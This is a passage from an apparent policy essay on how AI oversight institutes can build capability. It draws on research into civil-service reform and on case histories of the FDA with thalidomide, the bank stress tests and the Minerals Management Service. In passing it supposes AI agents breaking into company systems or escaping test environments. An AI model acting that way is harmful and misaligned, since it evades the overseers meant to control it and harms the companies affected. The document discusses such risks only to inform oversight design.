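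Narrow work can also be cheap. Adan and colleagues describe a Ugandan organization, Sunbird AI, that studied speech recognition in two African languages with about 20 hours on advanced chips. South African universities tested how well models recognize sentiment in local languages, using their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. Both teams controlled their work from design to publication. By contrast, Uhura, a larger African benchmark, tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, and some of its authors worked there. A company can withdraw credits, so even a small institute needs some computing power of its own.

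Specializing can also be an excuse for avoiding difficult work. Australia mostly imports its AI, and a commentator at hey.paris argues that testing models after their worldwide release is "less prevention than documentation". Such tests come too late to affect the release, but a hospital or ministry may still be deciding whether to use the model. France's institute recommends that evaluators with few resources first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. A small institute has a function if it can name a purchase that its findings stopped, or a fault in a model's Kiswahili that the developer fixed after its report.

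An institute should also be able to repeat its work from a joint test without the test's leaders. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun either of the exercises it took part in. Kenya doesn't need one for the language test, because the prompts are public on Moonshot. Kenyan staff could run the Kiswahili set on a new open-weight model every year and publish the results. Doing so would show that the joint test had taught them to run tests themselves. If a lack of chips or engineers stopped them, donors would know what to fund.

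Sharing tools is easy to check, because outsiders can see whether other evaluators use them, as they do the UK's Inspect. The role of contact point is harder to judge, because any institute can list an email address and send someone to meetings. The test comes when an AI agent breaks into a company's systems in the institute's country. An institute that learned of the break-in from the newspapers would be a contact point in form only. A dated record would show whether the developer or another institute warned it, whom it told, and whether those people acted in time.

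## What has made weak public agencies more capable?

Japan is trying to strengthen its AI institute with money and staff. In India, that remedy did little to improve teacher attendance. Researchers have also studied what happens when governments give officials more discretion, raise their pay, hire them on merit, shield an agency from the rest of the state, or let a team work on a problem by trial and error. Most of these studies looked at poorer countries and at work such as buying supplies or digging wells, so whether a result applies to AI oversight depends on why the remedy worked.

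### Letting officials decide

The strongest evidence on discretion comes from Punjab, a province of Pakistan, where government offices buy their own paper, pens and other ordinary goods. Auditors check each purchase before the money is released, and some hold the paperwork for months. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat ran a field experiment there with 600 procurement officers. They randomly assigned the officers to four groups. One faced fewer checks, one could earn bonuses for good value, one got both changes, and one carried on as before.

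Giving purchasing officers more freedom, with no bonus, cut prices by about 9 percent without lowering quality. It helped most where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses made little difference except where the auditor was prompt, since a reward for buying well is of little use to an officer who can't get purchases approved.

*Autonomy*, a VoxDev summary for a general audience, concludes that checks before a purchase are probably doing more harm than good in many places. It recommends rigorous audits after the purchase instead. Such audits are practical for pens because an auditor can look up what another office paid for the same pens.

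Other researchers have asked the same question about a much wider range of government work, but without an experiment. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) used independent engineers' assessments of about 4,700 projects in Nigeria, mostly construction such as boreholes, dams and roads. It also surveyed the organizations responsible and scored each one on how much discretion its staff had and how much managers monitored, rewarded and punished them. *Management and bureaucratic effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2017) repeated the exercise in Ghana, surveying nearly 3,000 civil servants.

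| | Nigeria | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4,721 | 3,628 |
| Organizations carrying them out | 63 | 31 |
| Projects never started | 38% | 21% |
| Projects fully completed | 31% | 34% |
| Chance of completion with more autonomy | 16% higher | 27% higher |
| Chance of starting with more monitoring and incentives | 16% lower | 8% lower |

"More" in the last two rows means one standard deviation more, roughly the difference between an average organization and one that scores above five in six of the others. The comparisons hold the type of project constant because some types are much harder than others. Nigerian organizations never started 79 percent of their small dams, compared with 20 percent of their training projects.

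These are correlations, and they could partly run the other way. Managers may trust good staff with more freedom, and a failing department may attract inspectors. The Punjab experiment makes it more plausible that freedom itself helps, because it assigned that freedom at random. The measure of success is also crude, since it counts a project as complete even if the borehole is in the wrong village or the report is useless. In Ghana the data came from the organizations' own quarterly and annual reports, which are easier to inflate than an engineer's findings from a site visit.

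Still, the Ghanaian results are more relevant to AI, because nearly three quarters of the projects there were non-construction work such as training, policy development and permits. Rasul et al. (2020), in *Management, organizational performance, and task clarity*, found that monitoring and incentives did less harm when the task was clear in advance. Autonomy helped more when people could tell afterwards whether staff had completed the task.

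An AI evaluator's task is usually unclear in advance, since nobody can write down which flaws to look for in a model that doesn't exist yet. That is a reason to give evaluators discretion. Whether anyone can check the work soon afterwards depends on the work:

| Oversight work | What shows how well staff did it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting a model | Whether it arrives, and in what form | Days or weeks |
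| Searching for flaws | The share of planted flaws they find | Weeks |
| Measuring an open-weight model's abilities | Other testers' attempts to repeat the result | Weeks or months |
| Predicting misuse | Whether the misuse happens | Months |
| Deciding that a model won't cause a catastrophe | Often nothing | Years, if ever |

A government could let an institute choose which models to test and how, and then audit the kinds of work near the top of the table. The time estimates are rough, but the order seems fairly reliable. Judgments about catastrophes can't be checked against anything like the price of a pen, so a minister who leaves them to staff mostly has to trust the staff's judgment.

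The US center is far from this arrangement. The administration restricts what the center can publish, which reduces the staff's freedom and makes their work harder for outsiders to check afterwards.

There is less evidence for tying individual evaluators' pay to results. Ghana and Zambia have tried repeatedly since 1990 to link civil servants' performance to rewards or sanctions. Williams and Yecalo-Tecle (2019), in *Civil service reform and performance management in Ghana and Zambia since 1990*, found no case in either country where the link worked and lasted. Paying evaluators for each flaw they find would also run into Goodhart's law, because the number of flaws found would become a worse measure of their work once their pay depended on it.

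### Paying more

Experimental evidence also supports higher pay, though on a narrower question. In 2011 the Mexican government wanted to hire 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi arranged for the advertised wage to vary at random across recruitment sites. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, 65 sites offered 5,000 pesos a month and the other 41 offered 3,750.

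The higher wage attracted better-qualified applicants. They scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test, or about 3 points on the usual scale, and had earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs. They also scored slightly higher, by 0.09 standard deviations, on a test of public service motivation, which is evidence against the concern that higher pay attracts people who care less about public service.

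Pay had a larger effect on whether people took the job. At the lower wage, 42.9 percent of those offered the job accepted, and the higher wage added 15.1 percentage points. If the program had made one offer for each of its 350 posts, about 150 people would have accepted at the lower wage and about 203 at the higher one. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) estimates a labor supply elasticity of about 2, meaning a 1 percent higher wage brings in about 2 percent more workers.

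The higher wage also made up for unattractive postings. Among people offered the lower wage, every extra ten kilometers from home cut acceptance by 2.7 percentage points. At the higher wage, distance had almost no effect.

The researchers studied only hiring, not whether the better applicants did better work. Well-paid agents with high IQs could still have failed to show up, and J-PAL notes that performance also depends on how the institution holds its staff to account.

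The Mexican result also may not apply to AI institutes. Applicants in Mexico had earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month in their last job, so one of the two offers was somewhat below the going rate and the other somewhat above it. AI institutes aren't competing in that range, since even the UK institute pays less than the companies. Raising an offer from a quarter of the private salary to a third (invented figures) would be a 33 percent increase, the same as in Mexico, but nobody has tested whether it would have a similar effect.

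Pay may matter most to someone who already wants the job for the work or the influence and has to decide whether they can afford to take it. Higher pay might also compensate for a rule against publishing, by analogy with the remote postings. An institute could find out with little effort by recording why candidates turn it down.

### Hiring on merit

The case for merit hiring is much older than the case for higher pay, but the evidence for it is weaker. Max Weber argued about a century ago that officials chosen for ability and given secure careers would serve a growing economy better than officials who owed their posts to a patron. To test this, Evans and Rauch (1999), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, drew on 126 country experts to score the main economic agencies in 35 developing countries on how far they recruited by merit and offered predictable, rewarding careers. Countries with higher scores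 grew faster between 1970 and 1990, even after allowing for differences in initial income and education.

Merit hiring and long careers may make an agency more capable for several reasons. Examinations keep out people who can't do the work. Colleagues who were all hired for their ability are more likely to take the organization's standards seriously than people who know they were hired through family connections. And an official who expects thirty years of promotions has more to lose from taking a bribe.

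This is plausible, but national growth has many causes, and a few fast-growing countries could account for much of the result in a sample of 35. Cornell, Knutsen and Teorell (2020), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, reexamined the question with data from countries across the world, some of it going back to 1789. According to a summary by Lund University, they found that earlier comparisons between countries had "vastly overstated" the relationship between merit-based bureaucracy and growth. If such bureaucracy does raise growth, the effect may be short-term and stronger in recent decades.

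A more recent paper, *On mechanisms of meritocratic recruitment*, uses fourteen years of cross-national data and finds support for two ways merit hiring might help. It brings in more competent officials, and it makes officials more impartial, because people who don't owe their jobs to politicians can more easily resist them. But the paper again compares whole countries, so it can't show how long a single agency would take to improve after changing its hiring rules.

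AI oversight bodies seem to meet Evans and Rauch's first condition, hiring on merit, but not their second, offering long careers. The UK institute's hiring exemptions still let it choose on merit, but they are for fixed-term posts, so it can't offer most specialists a long career. Evaluators on short contracts have to think about their next employer, and for many the obvious one is a company whose models they are testing. That weakens the deterrent a long career is supposed to provide.

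Impartiality also requires some protection after hiring, which Collin Burns lacked during his four days as director of the US center.

### Protecting one agency

A government that can't reform its whole civil service may still be able to build one good agency. The sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell spent nearly two years in West Africa studying organizations that worked well inside mostly ineffective states. In Ghana she compared her main cases with similar units of the same parent organizations, so that each pair shared the same laws, politicians and pay rules.

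McDonnell, in *Patchwork Leviathan*, argues that the distribution of scarce resources matters as well as the amount. If a country spreads a hundred skilled officials who are used to working to a professional standard over fifty departments, they are outnumbered everywhere and soon adopt local habits. If it puts fifty of them in one office, most people there can keep working to that standard and it becomes the norm. The office still depends on the rest of the state for money, approvals and information. Opalo's *Patchwork Leviathans* quotes McDonnell as saying that such units have to manage the disruptions this causes.

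One of her historical cases is China's Salt Inspectorate. In 1913 the new republic borrowed £25 million from a group of foreign banks and pledged its salt tax as security. The banks insisted on a say in collecting the tax, so a Chinese chief inspector and a foreign associate ran the new Inspectorate jointly, and pairs of Chinese and foreign officials ran its district offices. Richard Dane, the first foreign associate, had administered salt taxes in British India. Collectors had to pay the money into designated banks, and withdrawals needed signatures from both sides.

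The Inspectorate recruited by examination, paid well and moved its staff between districts, which made it harder for local merchants and officials to win them over. Within a few years it was collecting enough to cover the loan and leave a surplus for the government. But it couldn't stop regional military commanders from seizing a growing share of the money in the 1920s.

Two conditions seem to have helped the Inspectorate. Anyone with access to the bank accounts could see how much money had come in, and so could spot a dishonest or idle district office fairly soon. The Inspectorate also had powerful protectors in the foreign banks, whose money was at stake. Their protection obviously weakened Chinese sovereignty, and few governments would want to copy the arrangement.

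ESID, a research program on effective states, finds that pockets of effectiveness, meaning agencies that work well within weak states, suit problems that relatively few highly trained officials can handle, such as controlling inflation. They are less likely to improve services that depend on large numbers of people, such as schools. In Ghana, Kenya, Uganda and Zambia, the successful agencies relied on coalitions of rulers and senior officials. A dominant leader isn't enough. ESID's comparison of Uganda and Rwanda found that elites also had to feel threatened before they would support such agencies as part of a wider effort to build the state.

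A small, highly trained group can test frontier models, and the UK institute looks a lot like one of McDonnell's clusters. It has over a hundred technical staff in one place, and several prime ministers have protected it. The same approach can't be expected to work for every part of AI oversight, because supervising hiring software and medical tools in 27 EU countries takes many scattered officials, which makes it more like running schools.

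Rich countries can also have pockets of this kind. According to the Kellogg Institute, McDonnell's 2017 article drew on the nineteenth-century United States. For an AI institute, the most worrying part of the theory is probably that these pockets depend on a coalition to protect them. The US center has much of the talent but has lost its protectors, and the UK institute could lose its protectors after an election.

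### When governments copy the protection

The Salt Inspectorate's success suggests moving tax collection out of the finance ministry and into a separate body with its own management and more freedom over pay and hiring. Many African governments have done this over the past thirty years or so by creating semi-autonomous revenue authorities. Most early research found that tax revenue rose afterwards.

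*Semi-Autonomous Revenue Authorities in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Dom 2018) covers 46 countries between 1980 and 2015 and finds no robust evidence that the authorities raised revenue. The earlier studies had neglected the period before the reform. On average, tax revenue as a share of the economy dipped temporarily just before a country created its authority. Dom suggests that taxpayers may have expected disruption and complied less, or that governments may have created the authority in response to a bad year.

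A made-up example shows why the dip matters. A country normally collects 15 percent of its national income in tax. One year it collects only 13 percent, and the alarmed government sets up a revenue authority. The next year collection is back at 15 percent. The authority appears to have added two percentage points when that year is compared with the one before the reform, but it has added nothing relative to the ordinary level.

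The average could hide some authorities that did well and others that did badly. The reform may also have had benefits other than revenue, as *Semi-autonomous revenue authorities in sub-Saharan Africa* points out. But on this evidence, a government that created a revenue authority mainly to collect more tax had little reason to expect an increase. Dom suggests that a shared blueprint may ignore local politics and so make the reform less effective, but the revenue figures don't test this explanation.

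With these authorities, the reform didn't reliably work, even though tax revenue is easy to observe and finance ministers get the figures every month. So quick, visible results are not enough. Someone also has to be willing to act on them, and the agency needs real freedom to change how it works, which it may lack in practice even if the law grants it.

Some American lawmakers want to move the US center out of the Commerce Department, and some British campaigners want the UK institute to be established by statute. The African record gives little reason to think that legal separation by itself would make the staff better at their jobs, though either change might be worthwhile for other reasons, such as protection from abolition or the power to demand a model. The record also suggests that a reorganization can appear to work when it hasn't, because governments tend to reorganize an agency after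 a scandal, when things are unusually bad, and the next year will often look better whatever they do.

### Starting from a problem

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, who described the capability trap, have also proposed a way out of it. They call it problem-driven iterative adaptation, or PDIA. In Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock's *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation*, it has four parts:

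- Start from a problem that local people have chosen and care about, instead of from a foreign "best practice".
- Let staff experiment, including in ways that break with normal procedure.
- Get feedback quickly enough to change course, without waiting for an evaluation at the end.
- Involve many people, so that the solution is workable and has support beyond a few experts.

A senior official has to authorize this work at the start, because experiments take staff time from ordinary duties and some will fail. Andrews and colleagues want the reform to be politically supportable as well as technically correct, so the team also tries to win over more officials as results come in.

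The largest systematic trial took place in African finance ministries in 2018. Lawson and Harris (2023), in *Is the problem driven iterative adaptation approach (PDIA) a panacea*, followed it in six countries: the Central African Republic, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Lesotho, Liberia and Nigeria. In each country, a team of six officials chose a problem in how the government managed its money. They took an online course, attended workshops, and then worked on the problem with a coach. The program lasted eight months.

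The team in the Central African Republic chose a specific problem, the ministries' failure to spend their investment budgets. The government gave the procurement directorate a new way to communicate with the ministries, issued guidance on feasibility studies, trained staff to use it, and created a budget line to pay for the studies. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of domestically financed investment money that was spent rose from 1 to 56 percent in health and from 17 to 40 percent in education.

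Lawson and Harris also report progress in Lesotho and Liberia, but little or none in the other three countries. The Ghanaian team wanted to stop ministries from overspending, then discovered that senior people in government had approved much of the overspending. The Nigerian team wanted more money for health, which depended on political priorities and donors. The economist Richard Allen, whom Lawson and Harris cite, had warned that PDIA might be a technical response to problems that are basically political.

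This evidence isn't very good. Lawson and Harris say openly that they didn't try to measure the program's causal effect. They had no comparison group, and the countries had chosen to take part. A health ministry that spends 1 percent of its investment budget may simply be having a terrible year, as the African governments often were before they created revenue authorities, and its spending might have recovered without the program.

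The evaluators also made field visits to only three countries, the same three where they reported progress. They acknowledge that this may have biased the findings, partly because a well-organized team was easier to visit. The evidence that officials gained skills comes partly from a survey of the officials themselves, and only one Ghanaian and two Nigerians answered the final round.

What counted as progress is also debatable. Lawson and Harris think there was little risk of isomorphic mimicry because the changes were to procedures and skills, not laws. But Lesotho's progress included a revived committee and a new cash monitoring unit, and Liberia's consisted largely of a task force and a commitment to spend more on investment. An organization that was only trying to look capable could have produced all of these. The spending figures from the Central African Republic are much more convincing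 evidence of progress.

Lawson, Hegarty and colleagues (2020) were more enthusiastic in an earlier draft evaluation, *Interim Evaluation of the CABRI Building PFM Capabilities programme*, which shares some authors with the article. They called three successes out of six "impressive" compared with a failure rate of 40 to 70 percent for traditional projects. Three failures out of six is 50 percent, which is within that range. Their better argument is that the teams had only eight months, but that also means the evaluation can't show whether the gains lasted. They recommended extending the program to 20 months and working with fewer countries.

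I would put more weight on what they found about the conditions for progress, although six cases can't establish them firmly.

 

Teams made progress when they had defined the problem well, had a clear mandate and enough time, and had a senior official with enough influence who cared about the problem.

AI oversight bodies meet these conditions unevenly. The UK institute has senior officials who care and specialists who can work on a problem. The US center has no permanent head, so it is unclear who could authorize an experiment and stay long enough to see the results. The EU's AI Office has a small evaluation unit, so lack of time is the more likely obstacle there.

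A suitable problem for the AI Office is that it hears about incidents late or not at all. It could ask two developers to send a short weekly list of near misses for a month, in whatever form their engineers find easiest. Its staff could then compare the lists with what independent researchers find, see which kinds of incident were missing, and change their questions to the developers for the next month. The results would arrive within weeks, and the office would lose very little if the lists were useless.

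This approach is harder to apply to deciding whether to stop a release. As with the Ghanaian team, the obstacle may be a minister or president who prefers the present arrangement. The feedback is also worse, because an overseer can't responsibly allow the release of a dangerous model to see what happens. Its staff have to practice on planted flaws, retired models and simulated decisions, none of which puts them under the pressure of a real launch date.

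## How did other regulators learn to judge industries that knew more than they did?

Drug reviewers, bank examiners and offshore oil inspectors have all had to judge companies that knew far more than they did and were waiting for an answer. The United States has a well-documented case of each: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the sedative thalidomide, the bank stress tests of 2009, and the Minerals Management Service before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. People remember the first two as successes and the third as a failure. Because these cases were chosen for their famous outcomes, they can't show how often an approach works, but they do show what the staff could see and refuse when it mattered.

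### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the US (WETA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, 2026). Women in other countries were already taking the drug for morning sickness. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the previous month. It must have looked like an easy first assignment, since Canada and 20 European and African countries had approved the drug (Clarke, *50 Years Ago*).

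The FDA ran no trials and saw only what companies sent. It had seven full-time and four part-time doctors to read the whole industry's applications. It could refuse a drug only on safety grounds, and if it did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling. But Kelsey had a doctorate in pharmacology as well as a medical degree, and she could tell that the company's studies were thin. She replied that the application was incomplete, which made the company resubmit it and restarted the 60 days. She did this several times, while the company complained to her superiors.

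In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked the company about it, and then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Late that year, doctors abroad connected thalidomide with severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application.

Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, but only about 17 in the US, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Some of the American mothers had obtained it overseas, and others had received it from doctors as "investigative samples", which the company could hand out without approval. West Germany had more than 2,500 cases and roughly a quarter as many births a year as the US. If thalidomide had sold as widely and for as long in the US as it did in West Germany, it might have harmed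 about 10,000 American children.

Kelsey declined to approve thalidomide because the evidence for it was weak, though she hadn't predicted the birth defects. The decisive evidence then came from countries that had approved it sooner. Developers usually release a frontier model in many countries at about the same time, so an AI overseer who delays a release can't count on learning from another country's mistake, and the delay helps only if somebody tests the model in the meantime.

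### The burden of proof

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices for more than two years when thalidomide gave his bill a more urgent purpose. The resulting law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962, required companies to prove that their drugs were safe and effective, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* gives the standard for effectiveness as "substantial evidence". The law also stopped drugs from being approved automatically when the FDA did not respond.

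The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Before 1962, a company could sell a drug with unclear evidence unless an FDA reviewer objected in time. Afterwards, unclear evidence kept the drug off the market, so the company had a reason to run better studies. The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs it had approved since 1938, with help from expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences. By 1984 it had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 not effective for their claimed uses. Companies had been selling these products for years, and nobody had had the authority to require evidence that the products worked.

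Medicine already had a respected method for meeting the new standard, the controlled trial, in which researchers compare similar patients who do and don't receive a drug. No such method exists for showing that a frontier model is safe. If Kaur is right that no benchmark of feasible size can rule out very rare harms, a law that required proof of safety would either block every model or lead officials to accept an agreed set of documents as proof. A narrower requirement would be more workable, such as having developers show that their safeguards withstand a specified team of attackers for a specified number of days.

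The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the law alone doesn't explain the FDA's strength. Its reviewers had become stricter during the 1950s, and the 1962 law partly made official what they were already doing. He argues that an agency's power depends on its reputation with several audiences, including scientists, doctors, legislators and the companies it regulates. A company that expects competent and stubborn reviewers will do better studies before it applies, and a politician who overrules them risks being blamed if patients die.

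The FDA earned much of its reputation by resisting a company and being right, with an outcome everyone could see. Its reputation resembles Meyer and Rowan's legitimacy in other ways, but an organization can have that legitimacy without doing its job. The UK institute has a good reputation among specialists but hasn't had such a public test. A reputation can also outlast the ability that earned it, so it's weak evidence of how able an agency's current staff are.

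### The cost of delay and the user fees

An agency that guards its reputation has a reason to approve drugs too slowly, because the victims of a harmful drug are identified and shown on television, while few families of people who die waiting for a useful drug ever learn that a treatment existed. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by 14 months would lead to about 1,170 preventable deaths. Only a serious safety problem would justify that delay.

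The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 law in 1973. He calculated that companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He concluded that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Some of the fall had other causes, since introductions had begun to decline before the law and also fell in other countries. But the complaint had merit, and in 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

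In 1992, Congress responded to the delays by letting the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The money paid for several hundred more reviewers and support staff, and in return the FDA promised to decide on 90 percent of applications by a deadline. In 1997, Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months and kept the deadline for urgent drugs at six, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

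Carpenter and two colleagues then asked whether the deadlines had made reviews worse, and found that reviewers approved many drugs just before time ran out. MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, reported that 14 percent of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 others. The drugs approved near a deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, which increased the risk of heart attacks, according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*.

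These percentages amount to about 14 drugs in the deadline group and 6 or 7 in the other, so a few disputed classifications could change the result considerably. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reports that the FDA disputed the result and prepared a rebuttal. In the original analysis, drugs that missed the deadline did better than the deadline group, which suggests that rushing caused the problems, though there are too few drugs to be sure. If the cause were instead that difficult drugs take longer to review and are more dangerous, the drugs that missed the deadline should have done at least as badly.

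Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that he preferred a system driven "more by stable growth in FDA resources" and less by deadlines. His study is therefore an argument against hurrying reviewers, but not against hiring more of them. If the number of AI models grows faster than the number of testers, testers could make similarly rushed approvals in the last week of the 30-day window in the US order of June 2026.

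Critics of the fees also warned that the FDA would come to depend on the companies it judged. This problem would be worse for an AI overseer funded by fees, because five developers might pay most of its budget, while the FDA collects from a large industry. IFP estimated that an equipped US center would cost $84 million, or about $17 million each if split among five companies. They could easily afford it, but if one left or refused to pay, the center would lose a fifth of its money. Congress could reduce the risk by fixing the fee in law and paying the center the same amount whatever the companies do.

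### The bank stress tests of 2009

In early 2009 investors couldn't tell which large American banks would survive the recession. The banks knew their own loans best but had an incentive to sound confident. Regulators and bank officials quoted in *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, said the banks' internal tests hadn't comprehensively covered their portfolios.

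A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a bad economy and whether it would have enough capital left. Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. In late February 2009, supervisors from three agencies began testing the 19 largest banks at the same time. Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists did the work.

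The supervisors gave every bank the same "more adverse" scenario, in which unemployment rose to 10.4 percent by the end of 2010 and house prices ended 27.5 percent below their level two years earlier. Each bank sent in its own estimates of losses and revenue. The supervisors checked these, asked for more data and made independent estimates. In simplified form, they then calculated

capital left = starting capital + revenue − losses

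shortfall = required capital − capital left.

Banks had to hold common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, equal to 4 percent of their assets after weighting them by risk. A hypothetical bank with $500 billion in risk-weighted assets would need $20 billion. Suppose it starts with $27 billion and expects $25 billion in revenue. If the bank estimates its own losses at $30 billion, it ends with $22 billion and passes. If supervisors estimate the losses at $40 billion, it ends with $12 billion and has to find another $8 billion. The scenario and the pass mark are the same in both cases, so the result depends entirely on who estimates the losses.

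On 7 May the Federal Reserve published the results bank by bank. Ten banks needed a total of $74.6 billion in additional capital, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America alone. They had six months to raise the money privately, and the Treasury would supply whatever they couldn't. Nine succeeded, and the tenth, the car lender GMAC, took $3.8 billion of public money.

Markets had several reasons to believe these results. Officials who only wanted to calm people were unlikely to announce that more than half the banks had fallen short. The supervisors assumed that banks would lose 9.1 percent of their loans over two years, more than in any two-year period since 1921, including the Great Depression. Investors could see each bank's figures and compare them. The Treasury's promise also meant that a bad result would lead to new capital and probably not to a collapse, which made it safer for supervisors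 to be honest. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* (Ong and Pazarbasioglu, 2013), an International Monetary Fund study of American and European tests, calls credibility the "bedrock" of a crisis stress test.

The test had flaws. Critics thought the scenario too mild, and unemployment reached 10 percent at the end of 2009, slightly above the scenario's figure for that date. The assumed loss rates were harsh enough anyway. The 19 banks' total losses in 2009 were generally below half of the two-year estimate, though GAO found that credit card losses were slightly above half and that GMAC lost more in one year, in several categories, than the test had assumed for two. Confidence would have partly recovered without the test, because share prices had been rising since March and the government was supporting the banks in many other ways.

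Some banks complained that the Federal Reserve hadn't explained how it estimated losses. The supervisors published the scenario, the loss rates and the results, but withheld enough of the method that a bank couldn't work backwards to the answer it wanted. This approach is a useful precedent for an AI overseer.

### The European tests

European supervisors ran their own tests in 2010 and 2011, with much less success.

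| | US, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 | 91 |
| Banks that fell short | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | $74.6 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Who estimated losses | The banks, then supervisors independently | Mainly the banks, with checks by national supervisors | Mainly the banks, with more central checking |
| What happened next | Nine banks raised the money, one took public funds | Ireland needed a rescue within four months | The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia needed a rescue within three months |

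In 2010 investors worried mainly that some European governments might not repay their debts. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) explains that supervisors, in their stress tests, reduced the value of the government bonds that banks held for trading, but not of the much larger holdings that banks meant to keep. National supervisors also defined the capital benchmark inconsistently. Two Irish banks passed and later needed large amounts of new capital. A Next Finance opinion piece puts the banks' part of Ireland's €85 billion rescue at €35 billion.

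The supervisors may have understood the problem. But an official European test that assumed a member state would default might have frightened investors into causing the default, and Europe had no common fund to deal with failing banks. The supervisors therefore had a strong reason to leave out the danger that everyone else was watching. An AI institute could make the same mistake by testing how often a model refuses rude requests when outsiders are worried about agents escaping from test environments.

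In its 2011 stress test, the new European Banking Authority published about 3,200 figures for each bank, up from about 140. It wrongly passed Dexia, but the extra figures let investors apply their own assumptions about government bonds. An AI overseer that publishes detailed results would give outsiders a similar chance to correct it.

### The Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and started a spill of more than four million barrels of oil. The agency responsible for safety there, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had rules, permit forms and inspectors. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their income. It had about 1,600 staff for all three jobs, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*.

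The Minerals Management Service had about 60 inspectors for nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or about 65 facilities each, while the Pacific coast had 10 inspectors for 23 facilities, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI's in-house watchdog studying MMS operating gaps*. The number of producing deepwater wells in the Gulf had grown from 65 in 1985 to more than 600 in 2009, but the number of inspectors had hardly changed. An official from the Interior Department's inspector general's office told Congress that the Gulf inspectors had little direction about what to inspect or how. They learned mostly on the job, from guidance written between 1984 and 1991, and the agency had trouble recruiting because oil companies paid much more.

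The staff could see whether equipment was in place and a form was complete, but they had little means of judging a drilling decision. Before the explosion, the rig's crew ran a negative pressure test, in which they lowered the pressure in the well to see whether oil or gas would flow in. The readings were abnormal, but the crew wrongly concluded that the well was sealed. MMS had no regulation on how to run or interpret the test. The agency had also approved BP's spill response plan for the region, which listed walruses among the local wildlife. The Gulf of Mexico has no walruses, so it seems unlikely that anyone had read the plan critically.

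The agency also relied on the industry for technical standards. Many were written by the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's main lobbyist. The national commission on the spill said this lobbying role compromised the institute's reliability as a standard-setter, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*.

MMS had the legal power to refuse drilling permits. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the federal government's authority over the seabed as "plenary", or complete, and drilling there as a privilege that companies had to earn. But a reviewer had to give a reason for refusing a permit, and to find one, the agency's staff would have had to understand the well about as thoroughly as BP did. Officials also had little encouragement to look for one, because each refusal would delay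 government income.

The commission blamed the blowout on mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also said regulators had lacked the authority, resources and technical expertise to prevent those mistakes, according to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*. A later government report found no evidence that MMS regulations had caused the blowout, but accepted that they could be better, according to WRI's *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011). These findings are compatible, because stronger reviewers might have caught the companies' mistakes even if weak rules didn't cause the blowout.

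A month after the explosion, the interior secretary ordered the agency's breakup. Its revenue work went to a separate office, and in October 2011 the remaining work was split between two new bureaus, one for leasing and one for safety. Carrigan doubts that the agency's structure was the main problem. Politicians and the public had long wanted more drilling, and their attention returned to energy prices before BP had capped the well. Later events give this view some support. Oversight improved for six years and peaked at the end of the Obama administration, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. E&E News' *‘Broken’ Interior agency struggles 10 years after Gulf spill* recounts that under President Trump, the head of the safety bureau led changes to the rules on blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency.

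Moving the US center out of the Commerce Department would likewise remove one conflict of interest. But a president and Congress who mainly want faster AI development can still impose that preference on an independent agency through its budget and the choice of its director.

### Something to withhold

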